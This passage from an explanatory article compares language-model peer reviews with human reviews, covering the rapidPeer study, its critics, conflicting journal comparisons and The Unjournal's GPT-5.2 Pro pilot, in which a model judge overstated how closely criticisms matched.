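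The check counted a claim as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it. For example, a reviewer who said the bus memo gave no source for the price of a bus would be counted as wrong, because the source is in a footnote. A reviewer who said chargers take five years to install would not, even if the real figure were six months, because the memo doesn't mention chargers. The check therefore shows that Claude read the papers more accurately than the experts did, but it is a weaker test of whether Claude's points about the wider field were right.

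The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, who did use their knowledge of the field, seemed to find the opposite. They judged GPT-5.2's criticisms incorrect more often than those of a paper's top-rated human reviewer, but less often than those of the lowest-rated one. A typical expert would fall between those two reviewers, so GPT-5.2 may have been about as accurate as an ordinary reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than GPT-5.2. The two results are compatible if models have become better at reading papers but still make mistakes about what researchers in a field know or accept.

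### What the editors could not see

The editors read the reviews but not the papers. They could tell whether a criticism was clear, specific and useful if true, but they often couldn't tell whether it was true. They also couldn't know whether a review had missed the paper's main flaw. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) argues that they could not evaluate a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its author or a dedicated reviewer would. Erz adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects.

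The claim check partly answers this objection. King and Worthington also repeated the comparison after giving GPT-5.5 the full papers, and it still chose Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan. So the result does not depend on the judge not having read the paper. But this check again relies on GPT-5.5, whose criteria for what matters may be similar to Claude's. None of the judges was a human specialist who had studied the paper.

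The papers' authors could fill that gap, and rapidPeer already surveys them about their human reviews. But authors have biases too. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors prefer reviews that recommend acceptance, and Li concedes that authors might favour whichever review asks for less work. The preference for acceptance would matter less at rapidPeer, because its reviews aren't meant to give a verdict on publication.

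### From a better review to a better draft

King and Worthington showed that judges prefer the model's advice, but they did not measure whether following it leads to better papers. They could test this by randomly giving some authors a human review and others a model's, then asking specialists to compare the revised drafts without knowing which kind of review each author had received.

Li similarly complains that no study in the field has tested how model reviews affect a normal journal review. At many journals, authors must reply to every comment. Li once saw a model produce more than 30 points about one paper and imagines the authors' despair at having to answer each one. Li is much less worried about model reviews as optional second opinions. A writer who asks a model to criticise a draft is using it this way and can ignore most of a long list, though reading it still takes time.

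The study also compares reviews only in pairs, and the losing review can still contain the most important criticism the author receives. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, the models missed many of the good criticisms that human reviewers made. Claude's 132 wins are therefore not a good reason to turn down a human review when a writer can get both.

The sample of papers may limit how widely the result applies. King and Worthington say it included purely qualitative studies, while Erz relays the criticism that almost all of the papers were quantitative. In other tests, models have done well at checking statistics, so a quantitative sample would probably favour them. King and Worthington agree that more evidence is needed to extend the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclose a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, although the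 findings are unfavourable to its human reviewers.

Erz still considers the research careful in most respects, including its safeguards for keeping unpublished papers out of the companies' training data. A writer with a confidential draft should take similar precautions. Erz also uses language models to find remaining problems in papers before showing them to colleagues.

Turner, who thinks people should still decide what to publish, recommends a similar routine. The writer gives a current model the draft and the journal's reviewer guidelines, then writes the reply a human reviewer would expect. Paul Bloom, a journal editor, had Claude review a paper he had already submitted. Its review recommended rejection and two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run it before submitting.

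### Journal comparisons that disagree

Other researchers have compared models with ordinary journal and conference reviewers, and the results conflict. King and Worthington cite two comparisons from 2026, one at *BMJ Open* by Rajakumar and colleagues and one at a cardiology journal by Zancanaro and colleagues. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report early results from *The BMJ* in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*. Pichappan covers a conference track on real-time intelligent systems.

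| Papers | Reviewer models | Basis of comparison | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 at *BMJ Open* | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of the points raised | Human |
| 40 at a cardiology journal | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Ratings by two editors who did not know which reviews were which | Model, on five of seven criteria |
| 5 at *The BMJ* | GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ratings by one editor | Model, on several criteria |
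| 62 at a conference | ChatGPT 3.5, Perplexity, Qwen-3 Max, DeepSeek | Ratings by five experts in the field | Human |

Newer models should write better reviews, but the age of the models doesn't fully explain the results. The conference comparison included ChatGPT 3.5, which was years out of date, and the human reviews won by 3.98 to 3.15. The five models at *The BMJ* are also much older than Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them worked from the same single prompt, yet the editor rated them above the human reviewers for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70 out of 5) and for constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00).

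The scoring criteria may matter more. At *The BMJ*, the widest gap was in comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures, where the models averaged 3.72 and the people 1.80. Doctors who review a clinical trial may not see improving the prose as their job. Scoring reviews on such comments will favour a model, which comments on everything. The human reviews did better at *BMJ Open*, where reviews were compared on the detail and variety of their points. At the conference, people were better at criticising methods and relating a paper to earlier research, while the models were good at summarising and checking the format.

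The choice of judge could also explain some of the disagreement. Editors preferred the models' reviews at the cardiology journal, *The BMJ* and Harvard. People closer to the research, such as the experts at the conference, have sometimes preferred the human reviews. Li reports that Lemberger and colleagues (2026) found that authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally consider model reviews worse.

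The AAAI-26 survey is a large exception, because authors favoured the model's reviews even more strongly than committee members did. Biswas and colleagues used a newer model than most of these studies did and a system with several stages, which may have produced better reviews. The authors also knew which reviews came from the model and did not have to answer them point by point. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much the results depend on who judges the reviews.

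The study at *The BMJ* may eventually help, because editors and authors would both rate the same models' reviews of the same papers. The early results cover only 25 model reviews and ten human ones, but Alahdab and colleagues plan to include 200 submissions to four journals, a second editor and a survey of the authors.

### The Unjournal's pilot

Like rapidPeer, The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research. It focuses on economics and policy papers and pays each evaluator $350 to $450. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* describes a pilot in which GPT-5.2 Pro evaluated 55 papers that at least two experts had already assessed. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what was being rated.

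The Unjournal also compared the model's criticisms with those of its human evaluators. For some papers, it had listed the main points on which the evaluators agreed, and it used GPT-5 Pro to judge how many of these the model's review included. By GPT-5 Pro's count, the reviews included all three points on a paper about the benefits and risks of science and seven of eight on a paper about forecasts, but only 40% on a review of child-development studies. For that paper, the experts had asked whether a questionnaire was valid in India and whether the clinical cut-offs were right, while the model's review focused on the statistics for combining the studies.

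The Unjournal's staff read the matched criticisms themselves and found that some were not about the same problem. In the forecasting paper, the experts had found a unit conversion error, while the model had objected to the wording of a question about the cost of amino acids, a problem the authors had already acknowledged. GPT-5 Pro scored these as a 90% match, presumably because both concerned the cost of materials.

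A paper on forest regrowth had a similar problem. Human evaluators placed it at the 50th percentile and the model placed it at the 87th, even though GPT-5 Pro scored the model as covering 88% of their criticisms. The model may have identified the same flaws but given them less weight, or it may have missed an important one. The experts warned that the researchers had trained their prediction program on data from the same period as the regrowth it was meant to predict. The model's review questioned only whether the results would apply elsewhere, but GPT-5 Pro scored the two criticisms as a 75% match.

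The pilot is small and unchecked, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro was better or worse than the experts. But it does show why a writer with two reviews of a draft should compare them personally instead of asking a model to merge them. The model could treat a fatal flaw and a minor caveat as the same point, and the writer might then see only the caveat.
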